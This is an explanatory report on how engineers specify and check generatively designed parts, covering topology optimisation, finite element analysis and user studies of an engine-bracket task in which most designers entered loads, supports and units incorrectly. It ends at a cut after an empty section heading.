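# How people specify and check AI-generated engineering designs, and where their oversight fails

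## How generative design tools work and what the user must supply

In generative design, software produces the geometry of a physical part from criteria that a person states in advance. An engineer specifies the forces the part must carry, where it attaches to its surroundings, which spaces must stay empty, and the manufacturing method. The software returns one or more three-dimensional shapes. The engineer then chooses a shape, often edits it, and is responsible for the choice. Autodesk released such a tool in 2018 inside its design program Fusion 360 (now Fusion), and several competing programs have similar functions. Much of the appeal of these tools is that they can make parts lighter. Saadi and Yang, in *Generative Design*, cite a seat bracket that General Motors redesigned in Fusion, replacing eight components with one printed part that was 40% lighter and 20% stronger.

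### Criteria first, geometry afterwards

In ordinary computer-aided design (CAD), the engineer draws the part. *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create* (Gmeiner, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the traditional routine for designing a light bracket. The engineer models a first version, runs a structural analysis, adds or removes material based on the result, and repeats. The engineer must go through this cycle again for each other material or manufacturing process they consider, which makes comparing the options slow and tedious.

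With a generative tool, the engineer enters the criteria first and sees a part only after the solver (the program that calculates the shapes) has run. A run could take a few hours in the 2023 study. Gmeiner, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation*, set aside half an hour for a run that returned about 20 designs.

Saadi and Yang interviewed six designers who use commercial tools, and all six described the same overall process. The designer defines the inputs, evaluates what the tool generates, adjusts the inputs until the results are satisfactory, then selects a design and finishes it by hand. The interviewees took some inputs from user specifications and industry standards, and others from past experience or back-of-the-envelope calculations, so a load entered as an exact figure may be an estimate.

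### What the user supplies

A generative study in Fusion combines eight main kinds of input.

| Input | What it does |
|---|---|
| Preserve geometry | Marks bodies that must appear unchanged in the finished part, such as the rings around bolt holes |
| Obstacle geometry | Marks space that must stay empty, for instance for a bolt head or a wrench |
| Loads | Describe the forces that act on the part |
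| Fixed constraints | Mark supports: faces that the solver treats as unable to move |
| Material | Sets the stiffness, weight and strength of whatever fills the shape |
| Manufacturing method | Restricts the result to shapes that a given process can make |
| Safety factor | Sets how far the stress must stay below the strength of the material |
| Objective | Selects the quantity to optimise, usually mass or stiffness |

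The two geometry inputs, preserves and obstacles, determine where material may go. Autodesk's *Preserve geometry* defines preserves as the minimum geometry that the final shape needs, and users attach loads and constraints to them. Unless the user supplies a starting shape, the software makes one by wrapping all the preserves in a single envelope and cutting out the obstacles, according to Autodesk's *Guided Exercise*. Material can go anywhere in the remaining volume, including space that the user should have marked as an obstacle. In the wheel caster example in Autodesk's *Obstacle geometry*, the generated bracket grows into the wheel's space when the wheel has no obstacle body.

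The software can run without any obstacles specified. It requires only one preserve and one load case containing one load and one constraint. Inputs that meet this minimum can still fall far short of describing what the part must do.

Autodesk's *Design conditions* defines a load case as a set of loads and constraints that represents conditions the part will have to withstand. The constraints stand in for everything outside the model, such as the engine or frame the part bolts to. Autodesk's *Structural constraints in the Generative Design workspace* describes several types. A fixed constraint blocks movement in all three directions by default. A pin constraint applies to cylindrical surfaces and blocks radial, axial or tangential movement, while a frictionless constraint only stops a face from moving perpendicular to itself. When users choose a constraint, they are assuming something about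 how the neighbouring part behaves, and the solver cannot test that assumption.

*Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications*, McClelland's guide for spacecraft structures at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, shows most clearly how much engineering goes into these few inputs. McClelland advises engineers to document all known requirements, with the source of each, before they build the model. For a launch load, the engineer adds up the masses that the part supports, adds 20% for the part itself, and reads the matching acceleration from a standard curve. Two components of 5 and 10 kg give a total of 18 kg and an acceleration of about 32 times gravity, or a force of roughly 5,700 newtons. The engineer applies that acceleration along each axis in a separate load case, and the solver must satisfy every case, weighting them equally. Around each bolt hole, the engineer models an obstacle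 wide enough for the washer, the milling cutter and the positional tolerance, and deep enough to insert the bolt. The hole itself also needs an obstacle, because the solver will probably close it otherwise.

The user must also choose an objective. Autodesk's *Specify objectives in the Generative Design workspace* lists two, minimising mass and maximising stiffness, along with optional limits on vibration frequency, displacement and buckling. Maximising stiffness also requires a target mass, because otherwise the stiffest part would be the one that used the most material. McClelland prefers this objective for Goddard's structures and suggests starting with a target mass of 20% of the supported mass, then adjusting it until the design "looks good" by engineering judgement.

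Manufacturing methods limit the shapes the tool can generate. Milling on a 2.5-axis machine, for example, permits only stacked extrusions of flat profiles. The user can select several methods at once and receives a set of designs for each. Autodesk's *Manufacturing methods in the Generative Design workspace* warns that such restrictions typically reduce performance, and suggests also generating an unrestricted set of designs to see by how much.

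### Topology optimisation

The usual mathematical core of such a solver is topology optimisation, a method that decides where in an allowed space material should go so that a part carries its loads with little mass. The textbook version divides the space into many small elements and solves this problem:

minimise **f·u** over ρ, subject to **K**(ρ)**u** = **f**, Σ vₑρₑ ≤ V and 0 ≤ ρₑ ≤ 1

Here ρ lists the material density ρₑ of each element e, where 0 means empty and 1 means solid. The vector **f** contains the forces at the corner points (nodes) of the elements, and **u** contains the displacements of those nodes. The stiffness matrix **K**(ρ) relates the two, and depends on ρ because a solid element resists deformation more than an empty one. The volume of element e is vₑ, and V is the largest total volume of material the user permits.

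The compliance, **f·u**, is the sum of each force multiplied by the distance its point of application moves in the force's direction. A stiff part moves little under its loads, so low compliance means high stiffness. Supports set the entries of **u** to zero wherever they hold a node still. A force applied to a fully fixed node therefore adds nothing to the compliance, and the optimiser cannot lower the compliance by placing material to carry that force.

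*A new generation 99 line Matlab code for compliance Topology Optimization* (Ferrari and Sigmund, 2020) presents a program that solves the two-dimensional problem. In each round, the program computes the displacements for the current layout and then the sensitivity of every element, meaning how much the compliance would fall if that element received slightly more material. It then adds density to elements with high sensitivity and removes it from the others, within a fixed step size and the overall volume limit. Elements that the user has declared permanently solid or permanently empty don't change. They correspond to preserves and obstacles in a commercial tool.

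The best layout might be full of half-dense material that nobody can make. Ferrari and Sigmund use a standard remedy, which sets the stiffness of an element to E = E_min + ρₑᵖ(E₀ − E_min), where ρₑ is the element's density, E₀ is the stiffness of solid material, E_min is a tiny value for empty space and p is a penalty exponent. With p = 3, a half-dense element uses half the material of a solid one but supplies only about an eighth of the stiffness. Intermediate densities therefore add little stiffness for the material they use, which pushes the layout towards solid and void.

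This formula doesn't include stress limits, bolts or manufacturing processes. Commercial solvers add these in different ways, and they don't all optimise the same quantity. Fusion's mass objective, as McClelland describes it, removes material until removing more would violate the safety factor or another limit. SolidWorks' *Goals and Constraints* includes both compliance and the largest displacement at any single node, and Altair's *Optimization Objectives* includes vibration frequency as well as stiffness and mass. The solver in Amendate's *Safety Factor, Stresses, Failure Criteria & Resolution* is designed to load all the material up to a stress goal. Solvers also use different methods. Gmeiner and colleagues (2023) describe Fusion's tool as a combination of topology optimisation and genetic algorithms, which generate new candidates from earlier ones. The same criteria can therefore produce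 different parts in different programs.

Neural networks can now replace much of the iteration. *Optimize Any Topology* (2025) presents a network, trained on 2.2 million optimised designs, that lays out a 256 × 256 grid in about half a second, compared with nearly 70 seconds for a conventional solver. Its designs average less than 10% compliance error on randomly generated problems. However, many single attempts fail outright, and the failure rate is still 20% when the network generates eight candidates for each problem. The speed lets engineers try more ideas, but they must still specify as much as before, because the network also takes loads and supports as inputs.

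### Finite element analysis and the safety factor

The equation **K**(ρ)**u** = **f** comes from finite element analysis (FEA), which calculates stress and deformation numerically by dividing a part into small elements. Exact solutions rarely exist for complicated shapes, but each element has a simple relation between force and displacement. A computer can combine these relations into one large system and solve it for the displacements. These determine how far each element stretches or shears, which in turn determines the stress. Engineers also use FEA outside optimisation to check a finished part.

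Autodesk's *Safety factor calculation* defines the safety factor as the strength of the material divided by the actual stress. By default, Fusion divides the yield strength, the stress at which permanent deformation begins, by the von Mises stress, which combines the stresses in all directions at a point into one value. If an aluminium alloy yields at 270 megapascals and the highest calculated stress is 90 megapascals, the safety factor is 3. If the safety factor is below 1, the part will at least deform permanently. For brittle materials, Fusion can use the ultimate tensile strength instead of the yield strength.

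A solver's own stress figures are approximate. Autodesk's *Set up a Static Stress analysis of a generative design outcome* explains that Fusion's solver may let under 1% of the design violate the required safety factor so that generation can proceed. The solver also works on a coarse grid of cubes, which misses local stress peaks near bolts and other interfaces. McClelland therefore requires a detailed FEA before anyone makes the part, with smaller and smaller elements in the highly stressed areas until the results barely change. The guide's suggested starting safety factor of 2 to 3 for the generative study allows for some of this error. The final check generally uses 1.25 against yielding and 1.4 against breaking.

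Neither figure protects against an arbitrarily large error in the load. The equation is linear, so doubling the force doubles the displacements and stresses and halves the safety factor. A part with a calculated safety factor of 3 at 1,000 newtons has a factor of 1.5 if the true force is 2,000 newtons, and it yields at 4,000. Using smaller elements won't reveal the error, because the analysis uses whatever load the user entered.

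### Agents that write CAD code

A second family of tools starts from a written request. The user describes a part in ordinary language, and a large language model writes a CAD script that produces the solid when run. An agent built on such a model can also run the code, read the error messages, measure or render the part, and revise it over many rounds. This process has no compulsory fields and doesn't require a structural calculation unless the user or the developer adds one. Fusion needs at least one load and one constraint, but a language model can produce a bracket from a sentence that mentions neither, with dimensions the user never chose. The part may look sound while breaking a requirement that the request did state. The user still has to state the criteria, though the need to do so is less visible. Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Metacognitive Demands and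 Opportunities of Generative AI* that people doing a task by hand can leave many of their goals unspoken, while a prompt often has to spell them out.

### Three stages of the user's work

With either family, the software does the drawing, and the user's remaining work is mostly thinking. Gmeiner and colleagues (2025) group the difficulties of that work into three categories.

Intent formulation means turning what the part must do into inputs the tool accepts. The designer has to give all the necessary criteria at the start, as separate parameters, whereas in earlier practice they could emerge through modelling and testing. Slow solvers make this harder because every correction requires another run.

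Problem exploration means finding out what the part must do, including requirements that nobody wrote down. For example, a brief may state the force on a bracket but not mention that a mechanic needs room to turn a wrench. Exploration logically comes before formulation, though Gmeiner and colleagues list it afterwards, and in practice the two overlap. An engineer who draws a bolt hole by hand has to think about the bolt while drawing it, and an automated workflow removes many of these occasions to think about the part.

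Outcome evaluation means judging whether a generated design meets the real requirements. Designers judge this against their own understanding of the problem, so a limited understanding weakens the evaluation.

Gmeiner and colleagues attribute the loss of understanding to cognitive offloading, which means using a tool to do thinking that one would otherwise do oneself. Using a calendar to keep track of appointments is a harmless everyday example. Tankelevitch and colleagues argue that generative AI extends offloading to reasoning and producing ideas. They also report from psychological experiments that people with less confidence in their own ability offload more, even after researchers account for their actual performance. People can therefore rely on a tool because they misjudge their own competence.

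Their broader subject is metacognition, which means watching and steering one's own thinking, for example by noticing an untested assumption. They separate monitoring, which includes awareness of one's goals and realistic confidence in one's judgement, from control, which includes breaking a task into parts and changing a strategy that isn't working. They compare the user of generative AI to a manager who delegates. A manager must know what the team should achieve, turn that into clear tasks, assess the results, and decide what to delegate. Users face the same demands when they write prompts, evaluate output, and choose which parts of their work to automate. Gmeiner and colleagues apply this account to mechanical design.

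Tankelevitch and colleagues offer a framework built from existing research, with no new experiment. Much of their evidence on confidence comes from people using AI that gives advice or classifies things, such as chess assistants, and they state that comparable experiments with generative AI are missing. Their evidence on manufacturing design includes a 2023 study by Gmeiner and colleagues, and the successor to that study builds on the framework, so the two lines of work do not independently support each other. By contrast, the designers whom Saadi and Yang interviewed reported gaining a thorough understanding of their problem by repeatedly changing inputs and studying the results. These six designers were describing projects made with tools they already used, and half of them had more than three years' experience with generative design. Offloading is better read as a risk that depends on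 the user and the workflow than as a fixed effect of the software.

The link between specifying a design and checking it depends less on psychology, because the same mistake can affect both. Suppose an engineer never asks how a mechanic will tighten the bolts. The obstacle geometry then includes no wrench clearance, so the solver is free to put material there. The engineer later checks the designs against the requirements he or she has in mind, which still don't include wrench access. A wrong load also carries forward. The shape suits the load the engineer entered, and a stress analysis that Fusion sets up from the generative study uses the same loads, constraints and materials. The software never compares these inputs with conditions outside the model. The engineer has to do that, and may need several runs to notice that something is missing. In the 2023 study, most of the trained designers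 who attempted an engine bracket submitted one that failed its requirements.

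## An engine bracket that most trained designers got wrong

The most direct evidence on how well people specify a generated part comes from one task, which Gmeiner and colleagues gave participants in 2023 and again in 2025. Participants used Fusion's generative design feature to make a mounting bracket for a ship engine. The bracket connects the engine to a vibration-absorbing damper and had to be as light as possible while still carrying its load.

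Gmeiner and colleagues gave each participant a starter file with the connection holes and the outer dimensions that the part had to stay within. Participants added the loads, the supports, and the obstacle geometry that would leave room for the bolts and keep the part within those dimensions. They then ran the solver, reran it with new inputs if they wished, and submitted three designs.

The brief stated some requirements, such as the force the bracket had to hold. It didn't mention clearance for the bolts, although the bracket couldn't be mounted without it. Gmeiner and colleagues describe the task as a standard exercise in engineering education, and it resembled the worked example in an introductory video that the 2023 participants had watched.

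### Seven designers in 2023

The 2023 study lists 14 designers, seven on the bracket and seven on a second task, but one engineer did both, so there were 13 people. All had used CAD for at least two years, and none had used the AI tools in the study. They thought aloud as they worked so that the researchers could follow their reasoning. A researcher watched quietly for the first 30 minutes. Participants then continued alone, with pay and no time limit, while a program reminded them to keep talking after 20 seconds of silence. They could consult help files, video tutorials and user forums throughout, so "without help" here means without a guide.

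Gmeiner and colleagues then checked the brackets against the brief. They assessed the structural requirement by running a finite element analysis and measuring how much material each part used. For the shape requirement, they checked whether the bolt holes were clear and the part stayed within its permitted dimensions.

| Designer | Years in industry | Minutes | Iterations | Structure | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
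| Master's student, civil engineering, 27 | 2–5 | 61 | 3 | Fail | Pass |
| Doctoral student, mechanical engineering, 27 | 2–5 | 85 | 2 | Fail | Fail |
| Doctoral student, mechanical engineering, 25 | 2–5 | 54 | 2 | Fail | Fail |
| Master's student, mechanical engineering, 26 | 1–2 | 105 | 9 | Fail | Fail |
| Undergraduate, architecture and mathematics, 19 | 0 | 140 | 6 | Pass | Pass |
| Contractor, mechanical engineering, 64 | Over 30 | 122 | 6 | Fail | Fail |
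| Designer, mechanical engineering, 59 | Over 30 | 160 | 5 | Fail | Fail |

Of the seven designers, one met both requirements, one met only the shape requirement, and five met neither. In interviews afterwards, none of them said the task itself was too difficult. One of the five took a generated shape that used too much material and had blocked bolt holes, refined it by hand, and was satisfied with the result. That case suggests that a design could fail the structural requirement by being too heavy as well as by being too weak.

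The only person to succeed was the youngest, an undergraduate with no time in industry, while both engineers with more than 30 years of experience failed both checks. Seven people are far too few to show that experience makes no difference, let alone that it does harm. But the failures clearly weren't confined to people who had never designed a real part. Nor did persistence guarantee success. The designer with the most iterations, nine, failed both checks, and so did the one who worked longest. (The times presumably leave out most of the waiting, since a single run could take a few hours.)

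The 21 submitted brackets amount to seven independent results, one per participant, because each designer's three brackets came from the same inputs. Gmeiner and colleagues note that each set of three therefore met or missed the same criteria.

A pass-or-fail check also shows little about how close someone came. For a follow-up in which experienced peers guided newcomers, the researchers recruited guides who had shown a thorough understanding of the domain, the tool and the task. One of them was the 64-year-old contractor, whose own bracket had failed on both counts. He evidently knew a good deal that his score didn't reflect. But that knowledge is little help to someone who has to approve a part, because a bracket that is nearly right can still break or be impossible to bolt on.

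The second task in 2023 was to design a bicycle bottle holder made from flat printed grids that bend into shape when heated. Participants used SimuLearn, a research tool that predicts the bending with machine learning and returns results in seconds or minutes. Six of the seven submitted a holder, and almost everyone was neutral about the outcome or dissatisfied with it. The contractor gave up after two and a half hours. This task is weaker evidence about specification than the bracket, because the material was new to everyone and the researchers judged the results mainly by the designers' own satisfaction. The bracket was a familiar kind of part, with requirements that someone else could check.

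### Five unsupported designers in 2025

Gmeiner and colleagues used the bracket again in 2025 to test ways of helping people design it. They recruited 20 designers with mechanical engineering backgrounds from North American universities and a freelance platform. Fifteen had some form of support, and five had none. Those five were two master's students, a doctoral student and two researchers, and three of them had no industry experience. As before, all the designers knew Fusion but not its generative design feature.

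This time, a hands-on tutorial replaced the video. The schedule was tighter, with up to 70 minutes to specify the inputs and, after a break for the solver to run, up to 30 minutes to evaluate the designs. Participants could adjust the inputs and run the solver again, then return after an interview to choose their final designs. The unsupported designers worked for 37 to 83 minutes, averaging 59, compared with 104 in 2023.

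The scoring was also more detailed. Each bracket could earn one point on each of five criteria, and a designer's score came from the best of their three submitted parts.

| Criterion | What earned the point | Unsupported designers who earned it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural analysis | The part passes a finite element analysis | 0 of 5 |
| Load case | The loads and supports in the project file are feasible | 0 of 5 |
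| Mass | The part is neither extremely light nor extremely heavy | 0 of 5 |
| Fastener clearance | The bolt holes are clear | 2 of 5 |
| Part size | The part fits the permitted dimensions | 3 of 5 |

The five unsupported designers each scored 1 out of 5. Two left enough clearance for the bolts but broke the size limits, and the other three did the opposite. All five also set up the load case incorrectly, so they would have lost marks even without the bolt clearance criterion, which was arguably unfair because the brief never mentioned it.

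The load case probably accounts for more than one of the missing points, since the solver shapes the part around the loads and supports it is given. The results for the whole study fit this explanation, as the eight of 20 designers with a correct load case all earned the points for structural analysis and mass too. Only three of the other twelve passed the structural analysis. A score of 1 therefore probably reflects one serious error with several consequences, plus a separate error in the obstacle geometry, rather than four independent mistakes.

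Weak skills in structural analysis don't explain the result well either. The unsupported group rated their own proficiency in finite element analysis at 5.2 on average, higher than any supported group did. Two of the five gave themselves a 7, the highest rating anyone in the study chose, and both got the load case wrong. These are only self-ratings, though, and being able to run an analysis is different from deciding which forces and supports belong in it.

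### What twelve first-time users can show

Gmeiner and colleagues say that the unsupported group's poor results match those of 2023, and on the central point they do. Across the two studies, one of twelve unsupported designers produced a bracket that met all the requirements. The second study had different people, a different tutorial and a more detailed scoring scheme but much the same result, so the first was probably not a fluke of its seven participants.

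How often such users fail is much less certain. One success in twelve attempts gives an exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate of under 1% to about 38%. That range assumes the twelve were a random sample of first-time users, but they were volunteers, mostly students or university researchers. Most people like these would probably fail this task at a first attempt, though the data don't rule out a success rate of one in three.

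The second study wasn't an independent replication either, because the same research group wrote both papers and used the same tool and essentially the same task. If something in the brief or the starter file leads people towards a wrong load case, both studies would share the problem. It is some reassurance that the task can be done: before the 2025 study, mechanical engineers at the researchers' university and an outside user proficient in generative design all completed it without support. The people who failed were new to the feature, and we can't tell from their failures how long the difficulty lasts with practice. The tighter schedule in 2025 may have made the task harder, given that the one success in 2023 took six iterations and 140 minutes.

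The artificial setting could also have raised the failure rate. Participants knew that nobody would manufacture their bracket, and Gmeiner and colleagues acknowledge in both papers that people might have spent longer learning the tool in a real job. A professional would normally also have colleagues and a formal review. Other features of the studies may have lowered the failure rate. The volunteers were probably more interested in AI tools than the average engineer, and thinking aloud can make people notice gaps in their own reasoning. It's hard to say whether the net effect was to raise or lower the rate.

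A more basic gap is that neither study had a comparison group that modelled the bracket by hand. Gmeiner and colleagues write that designers struggled with an otherwise familiar task once they attempted it with AI assistance, but without that group, nobody knows how many of the twelve would have produced a sound bracket in ordinary CAD. Some might have made the same mistake about the loads in their own stress analysis. The researchers considered the full task, with its many combinations of material and manufacturing method, too complex to do without AI. That may be true, but they could have tested a simpler version with one material and one method.

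### Evidence from other teams

*Traditional vs. generative design* (Hall, 2024), a master's thesis at the University of Illinois, does compare the two ways of working, and its result points in the opposite direction. Twenty engineering students completed one task with conventional parametric modelling and a different one with generative design, and the generated parts were of significantly higher quality. The difference between the tasks may account for some of the gap. The two findings are also compatible, because a generated part can be better than the one a student would have drawn and still fail a requirement that matters. Hall's result is a good reason not to read the bracket studies as proof that generative tools make designers worse.

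The closest outside check on the bracket results comes from a university course in Norway. Peckham, Elverum, Hicks and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating and Characterizing the Systemic Variability When Using Generative Design*, collected nine designs for a monitor wall mount. Eight came from groups of graduate students and one from the course instructor. All used Fusion's generative design feature, with the same goal of carrying the greatest possible load with 100 grams of printed plastic. The students had attended lectures on generative design and on how print direction affects strength. Each group printed its own mount, and a testing machine loaded it until it broke.

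The weakest mount broke at 297 newtons and the strongest at 1,757, nearly six times as much. The instructor's design reached 1,055 newtons, less than two of the student groups' designs. The groups had received the same problem, but their inputs differed in which geometry they preserved, where they placed the supports, and where and in what direction they applied the load.

Peckham and colleagues report only one load test per design, and printed plastic varies in strength, so some of the spread is unrelated to the inputs. The groups' simulations, which ignored the effects of printing, varied even more in relative terms, from 100 to 984 newtons. But each group simulated its mount under the loads and supports it had given the solver, so the predictions differ partly because the groups were simulating different situations. The course also set no minimum load, so the study has no failure rate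 to compare with the bracket's. It does add evidence, from another team and another part, that people with similar training can give the same tool the same problem and get parts of very different strength.

There is even less evidence about experienced users. No other team appears to have repeated the bracket task as of late 2026, and no published study seems to have measured how often experienced users of generative design specify a part correctly. *Observations on the Implications of Generative Design Tools on Design Process* (Saadi and Yang, 2023) uses interviews with six designers to describe how people work with the tools, including how they handle qualities, such as appearance, that they can't enter as numbers, but it doesn't report a success rate.

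Engineers' accounts of their own projects have a similar limit. *Exploring generative design AI tools for astronomical instrumentation* (2026) describes the design of a chassis for a CubeSat, a type of small satellite. It reports that the tool was clearly useful for brainstorming, but warns that users can't see how the software arrives at a shape, which limits their ability to check its quality, and that the time needed to set up a study may outweigh the benefit of a lighter part. The paper covers one chassis, and the people reporting on it chose the project themselves. A test of experienced users would need several of them to specify the same part and someone else to check the results.

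## Errors in specifying loads and supports

In the 2023 bracket study, most designers learned over several attempts to set the supports and leave room for the bolts, but many never entered the loads correctly. Twelve of the 20 designers in the 2025 study also got the load case wrong. Some of these mistakes make a part too heavy and others make it too weak, and the software reports few of them. Gmeiner and colleagues found that half of the 2023 bracket users made unit errors, but neither study counts the other types of mistake.

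### Forces on a fixed face

One undergraduate in the 2025 study assigned a force and a fixed constraint to the same geometry. Gmeiner and colleagues note that this cancels the force's effect on the bracket. In the finite element equation **Ku** = **f**, displacements at fixed points are set to zero, so the support takes up any force applied there and the rest of the bracket doesn't deform under it.

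Divide the nodes into two groups, where group 1 can move and the supports hold group 2 still. The supports push back on group 2 with unknown reaction forces **r**, so the equation splits into two:

**K**₁₁**u**₁ + **K**₁₂**u**₂ = **f**₁

**K**₂₁**u**₁ + **K**₂₂**u**₂ = **f**₂ + **r**

The vectors **f**₁ and **f**₂ contain the forces that the user applied to each group, and the four blocks of **K** are the matching parts of the stiffness matrix. The fixed nodes don't move, so **u**₂ = 0. That leaves:

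**K**₁₁**u**₁ = **f**₁ and **r** = **K**₂₁**u**₁ − **f**₂

The first equation determines every displacement in the part and doesn't include **f**₂, so a force on fixed nodes changes only the reaction. If the user puts 12,000 newtons on a fixed bolt ring, the support pushes back with 12,000 newtons at the same spot, and the rest of the bracket carries none of the force.

A force applied to a fixed node causes no displacement, and therefore no stress. If every load in the study acts on fixed nodes, the compliance is zero for every possible layout and gives the solver no basis for keeping one element over another. A solver that minimises mass could keep removing material without ever reaching the stress limit. If only some of the loads act on fixed nodes, the solver shapes the part for the other loads alone, and the result may look like an ordinary, rather slender bracket.

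The argument applies to each direction separately. If a user releases a fixed constraint in one direction, a force in that direction will stress the part. Autodesk's *Common warnings or errors in simulation* describes a warning for studies in which all the loads act on fixed geometry, but allows such loads when, for example, the force and the constraint act along different axes.

Fusion blocks the simplest version of the mistake. Autodesk's *Structural loads in the Generative Design workspace* states that a load and a constraint can't be on the same face, edge or vertex. But a ring around a bolt hole has several faces, so under the rule as written, a user could still fix the ring's inner surface and push on its flat end. The force would compress the ring slightly and pass into the support a few millimetres away, so the bracket beyond the ring would still carry almost nothing. Gmeiner and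 colleagues don't explain how the undergraduate combined the load and the constraint, but this is one possible way.

Engineering training may encourage the error. Students learn to draw free-body diagrams, which show every force on an object, including those from its supports. Someone who copies such a diagram into Fusion will enter the support forces as loads and then add the constraint that the software requires, probably in the same place. In the forum thread *Meaning of structural constraints (fix) Generative Design*, Autodesk product manager Mike Smell advises against adding reaction forces, because the solver calculates them. Constraints belong where something holds the part, and loads belong where forces enter it. A force on a fixed face has no effect, which is harmless if the force is a redundant reaction but not if it was the user's only entry for the real load.

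### Too many supports or too few

An over-constrained load case includes supports that don't exist in reality. In the extreme case, a force is applied to a fixed face, so none of the load enters the part. Perhaps more often, an extra support elsewhere takes some of the load that the part should carry.

Suppose an arm sticks out 200 millimetres from a wall and a force of 1,000 newtons presses down on its midpoint. The bending moment at the wall is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 newton-metres. If the user also fixes the far end, perhaps because the arm touches a cover there, the solver treats the arm as held rigidly at both ends. For a uniform beam, the largest moment is then only 25 newton-metres, so the solver could produce an arm about a quarter as strong as it needs to be. The calculation is the same even if the cover is thin sheet metal. Autodesk's *Constraints behavior in Fusion Simulation* explains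 that all loads pass through the constraints into the ground and never reach the neighbouring part, so a constraint has no strength limit.

Some designers in the 2023 study over-constrained the engine bracket so much that the loads had no effect. A few worked out the cause by sketching a free-body diagram and explaining the forces to themselves.

Too few supports usually cause a visible failure. A rigid object can slide along three axes and turn about three. If the supports leave any of these six movements free, the part can move without deforming, and the equation for **u**₁ has no unique solution. In *Generative Design Fail*, forum user tommywengXCEDU reported that a study of an aircraft frame stopped at 9% every time with an error message. The frame's only support was a fixed vertex, which prevents sliding but leaves all three rotations free. Fusion's Pre-check had found no issues. According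 to Autodesk's *Pre-check of generative setup status*, that feature looks for problems such as a missing material or a load whose face no longer exists.

Autodesk engineer Hugh Henderson said the free rotations were one of two problems with the frame. An aircraft in flight is not attached to the ground, so he suggested deleting the constraint and switching on "Remove rigid body modes", which balances the applied loads with calculated accelerations of the whole body. If that failed, he suggested fixing an entire face to get the solver running. nTop's *The model was found to have rigid motion* shows that other programs also stop visibly.

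This difference in visibility can push users towards too many supports. Anyone who adds constraints until the error message disappears will eventually get a result, and the software won't warn them about the last constraint they added. For example, unless the loads already balanced, a fixed face on the aircraft frame would have supplied forces that don't exist in flight.

### The full load on every hole

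A doctoral student in the 2023 study was entering a force of 12,000 for three targets in Fusion and wondered aloud whether the software would apply the full force to each or divide it among them. He said, "I hope it's being split evenly," but Fusion was applying the full force to each target.

Autodesk's *Apply loads to a generative model* still describes a tool that applies the full force entered to each selected target. When a user selects several targets, the "Force Per Entity" option appears, switched on and greyed out so that the user can't change it. In Autodesk's example, 0.5 newtons on each of three faces makes a total of 1.5 newtons. If three bolt holes should share 12,000 newtons, the user has to enter 4,000, because entering 12,000 produces a total of 36,000.

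A solver minimizing mass adds material to carry the tripled load. A rod in tension needs three times the cross-section. A solid square arm in bending needs about 2.1 times the cross-section, because its strength grows with the cube of its width. In the study by Gmeiner and colleagues, the error also led to unnecessarily strong and bulky brackets.

An error that scales every load equally is harder to see when the goal is to maximize stiffness for a set mass. Tripling every force triples every displacement and multiplies the compliance of every layout by nine, so the same layout remains the best. Unless a stress limit affects the design, the shape is correct but the calculated stresses are wrong.

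Overstating a load isn't always cautious, because it can change the direction of the combined force. Suppose a bracket carries 12,000 newtons downwards and 3,000 sideways at the same time, which combine into a force about 14 degrees from vertical. If the user accidentally triples only the downward part, the solver designs for a force about 5 degrees from vertical and may put some of the extra material where it doesn't help carry the real force.

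The designers had good reason to expect an even split. Fusion's own Simulation workspace, where engineers analyse finished parts, does divide a force among the selected faces by default, in proportion to their area. Applying the full force to each face is optional, according to Autodesk's *Force loads in the Simulation workspace*, which describes both settings. Other companies' programs differ too. SolidWorks applies the specified force to each entity, according to its *Summary of Force and Torque Load*, while PTC's *Force Load* describes an option to enter a total that the software distributes by size. In *Generative Design - Structural Load - Force per Entity?*, a thread on Autodesk's forum, a user asked whether 1,600 newtons on five faces meant 1,600 or 8,000 in total. Another user confirmed that each face received the full load, and a third then called the permanently greyed-out box useless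 and confusing.

Most designers in the 2023 study expressed doubt about how Fusion would distribute the load, but only a few found and corrected the mistake. Gmeiner and colleagues found that participants used help pages and forums mainly for interface problems. When they were unsure what a parameter meant, they often kept the default or tried to infer its effect from the finished design. A bulky bracket is poor evidence of what one parameter does, because a wrong unit, a high safety factor or a weak material could also explain the bulk.

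Adding up the support reactions would be a better test, because in a static calculation they must balance every load the user applied. If the reaction at the damper is 36,000 newtons and the engine should press down with only 12,000, the duplication is obvious. This test would miss a force applied to a fixed face, though, because the reaction there includes the vanished force and the total still comes to 12,000.

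Even the corrected entry of 4,000 newtons per hole assumes that the bolts share the load equally. Altair's *Fastener and Hole Constraints* notes that the forces on fasteners can vary widely within a structure, and that changing the structure's layout changes the load on each one. An even split is a reasonable starting point for three similar bolts around a central load, but much less so if the engine's weight sits mostly over one of them.

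### Wrong units and mismatched sizes

Half of the users in the 2023 bracket task made mistakes converting the loads into the unit Fusion expected. Gmeiner and colleagues don't report which units the users confused or how large the errors were.

One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so a user who reads 12,000 pounds in a brief and types 12,000 into a field for newtons enters less than a quarter of the load. The reverse mistake makes the load 4.45 times too large. Confusing kilograms with newtons causes a larger error. A mass of 1,200 kilograms weighs about 11,800 newtons, so typing 1,200 leaves out nearly nine-tenths of the load. A mistake of this size would use up the whole margin of 2 to 3 that McClelland suggests for a generative study. Fusion lets users change the input unit so that they don't have to convert the value, but this only helps if they notice the mismatch.

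Two errors can also partly cancel, which makes them harder to notice. If the user types 12,000 newtons instead of 12,000 pounds and Fusion applies the full load to each of three holes, the total is 36,000 newtons instead of about 53,400. The part would be designed for two-thirds of its real load, but its proportions might look normal.

A unit error in only one of several loads can create a different problem, a large gap between the loads. Autodesk warns that if one preserved region carries 1 newton and another carries 10,000, the solver may run into numerical difficulties and leave out the smaller load. Someone could easily create such a gap by entering one force in newtons and another in kilonewtons without changing the unit.

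Some load errors produce a visibly broken part. Amendate explains that a region can separate from the rest of the part if the force on it is missing or too small, because its solver then has no stress to optimise there. One remedy on Autodesk's help page is to increase the load magnitudes. This may keep the part in one piece, but if the original loads were right, the study now uses the wrong ones. When a part comes out too heavy, users may be tempted to reduce the loads instead. One designer told Saadi and Yang about "decreasing some numbers" after some studies produced a solid block. This is a sensible way to explore the tool, but a load adjusted until the shape looks right no longer represents what the part will carry, so someone has to restore the real value before accepting a design.

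### Loads and supports on the wrong sides

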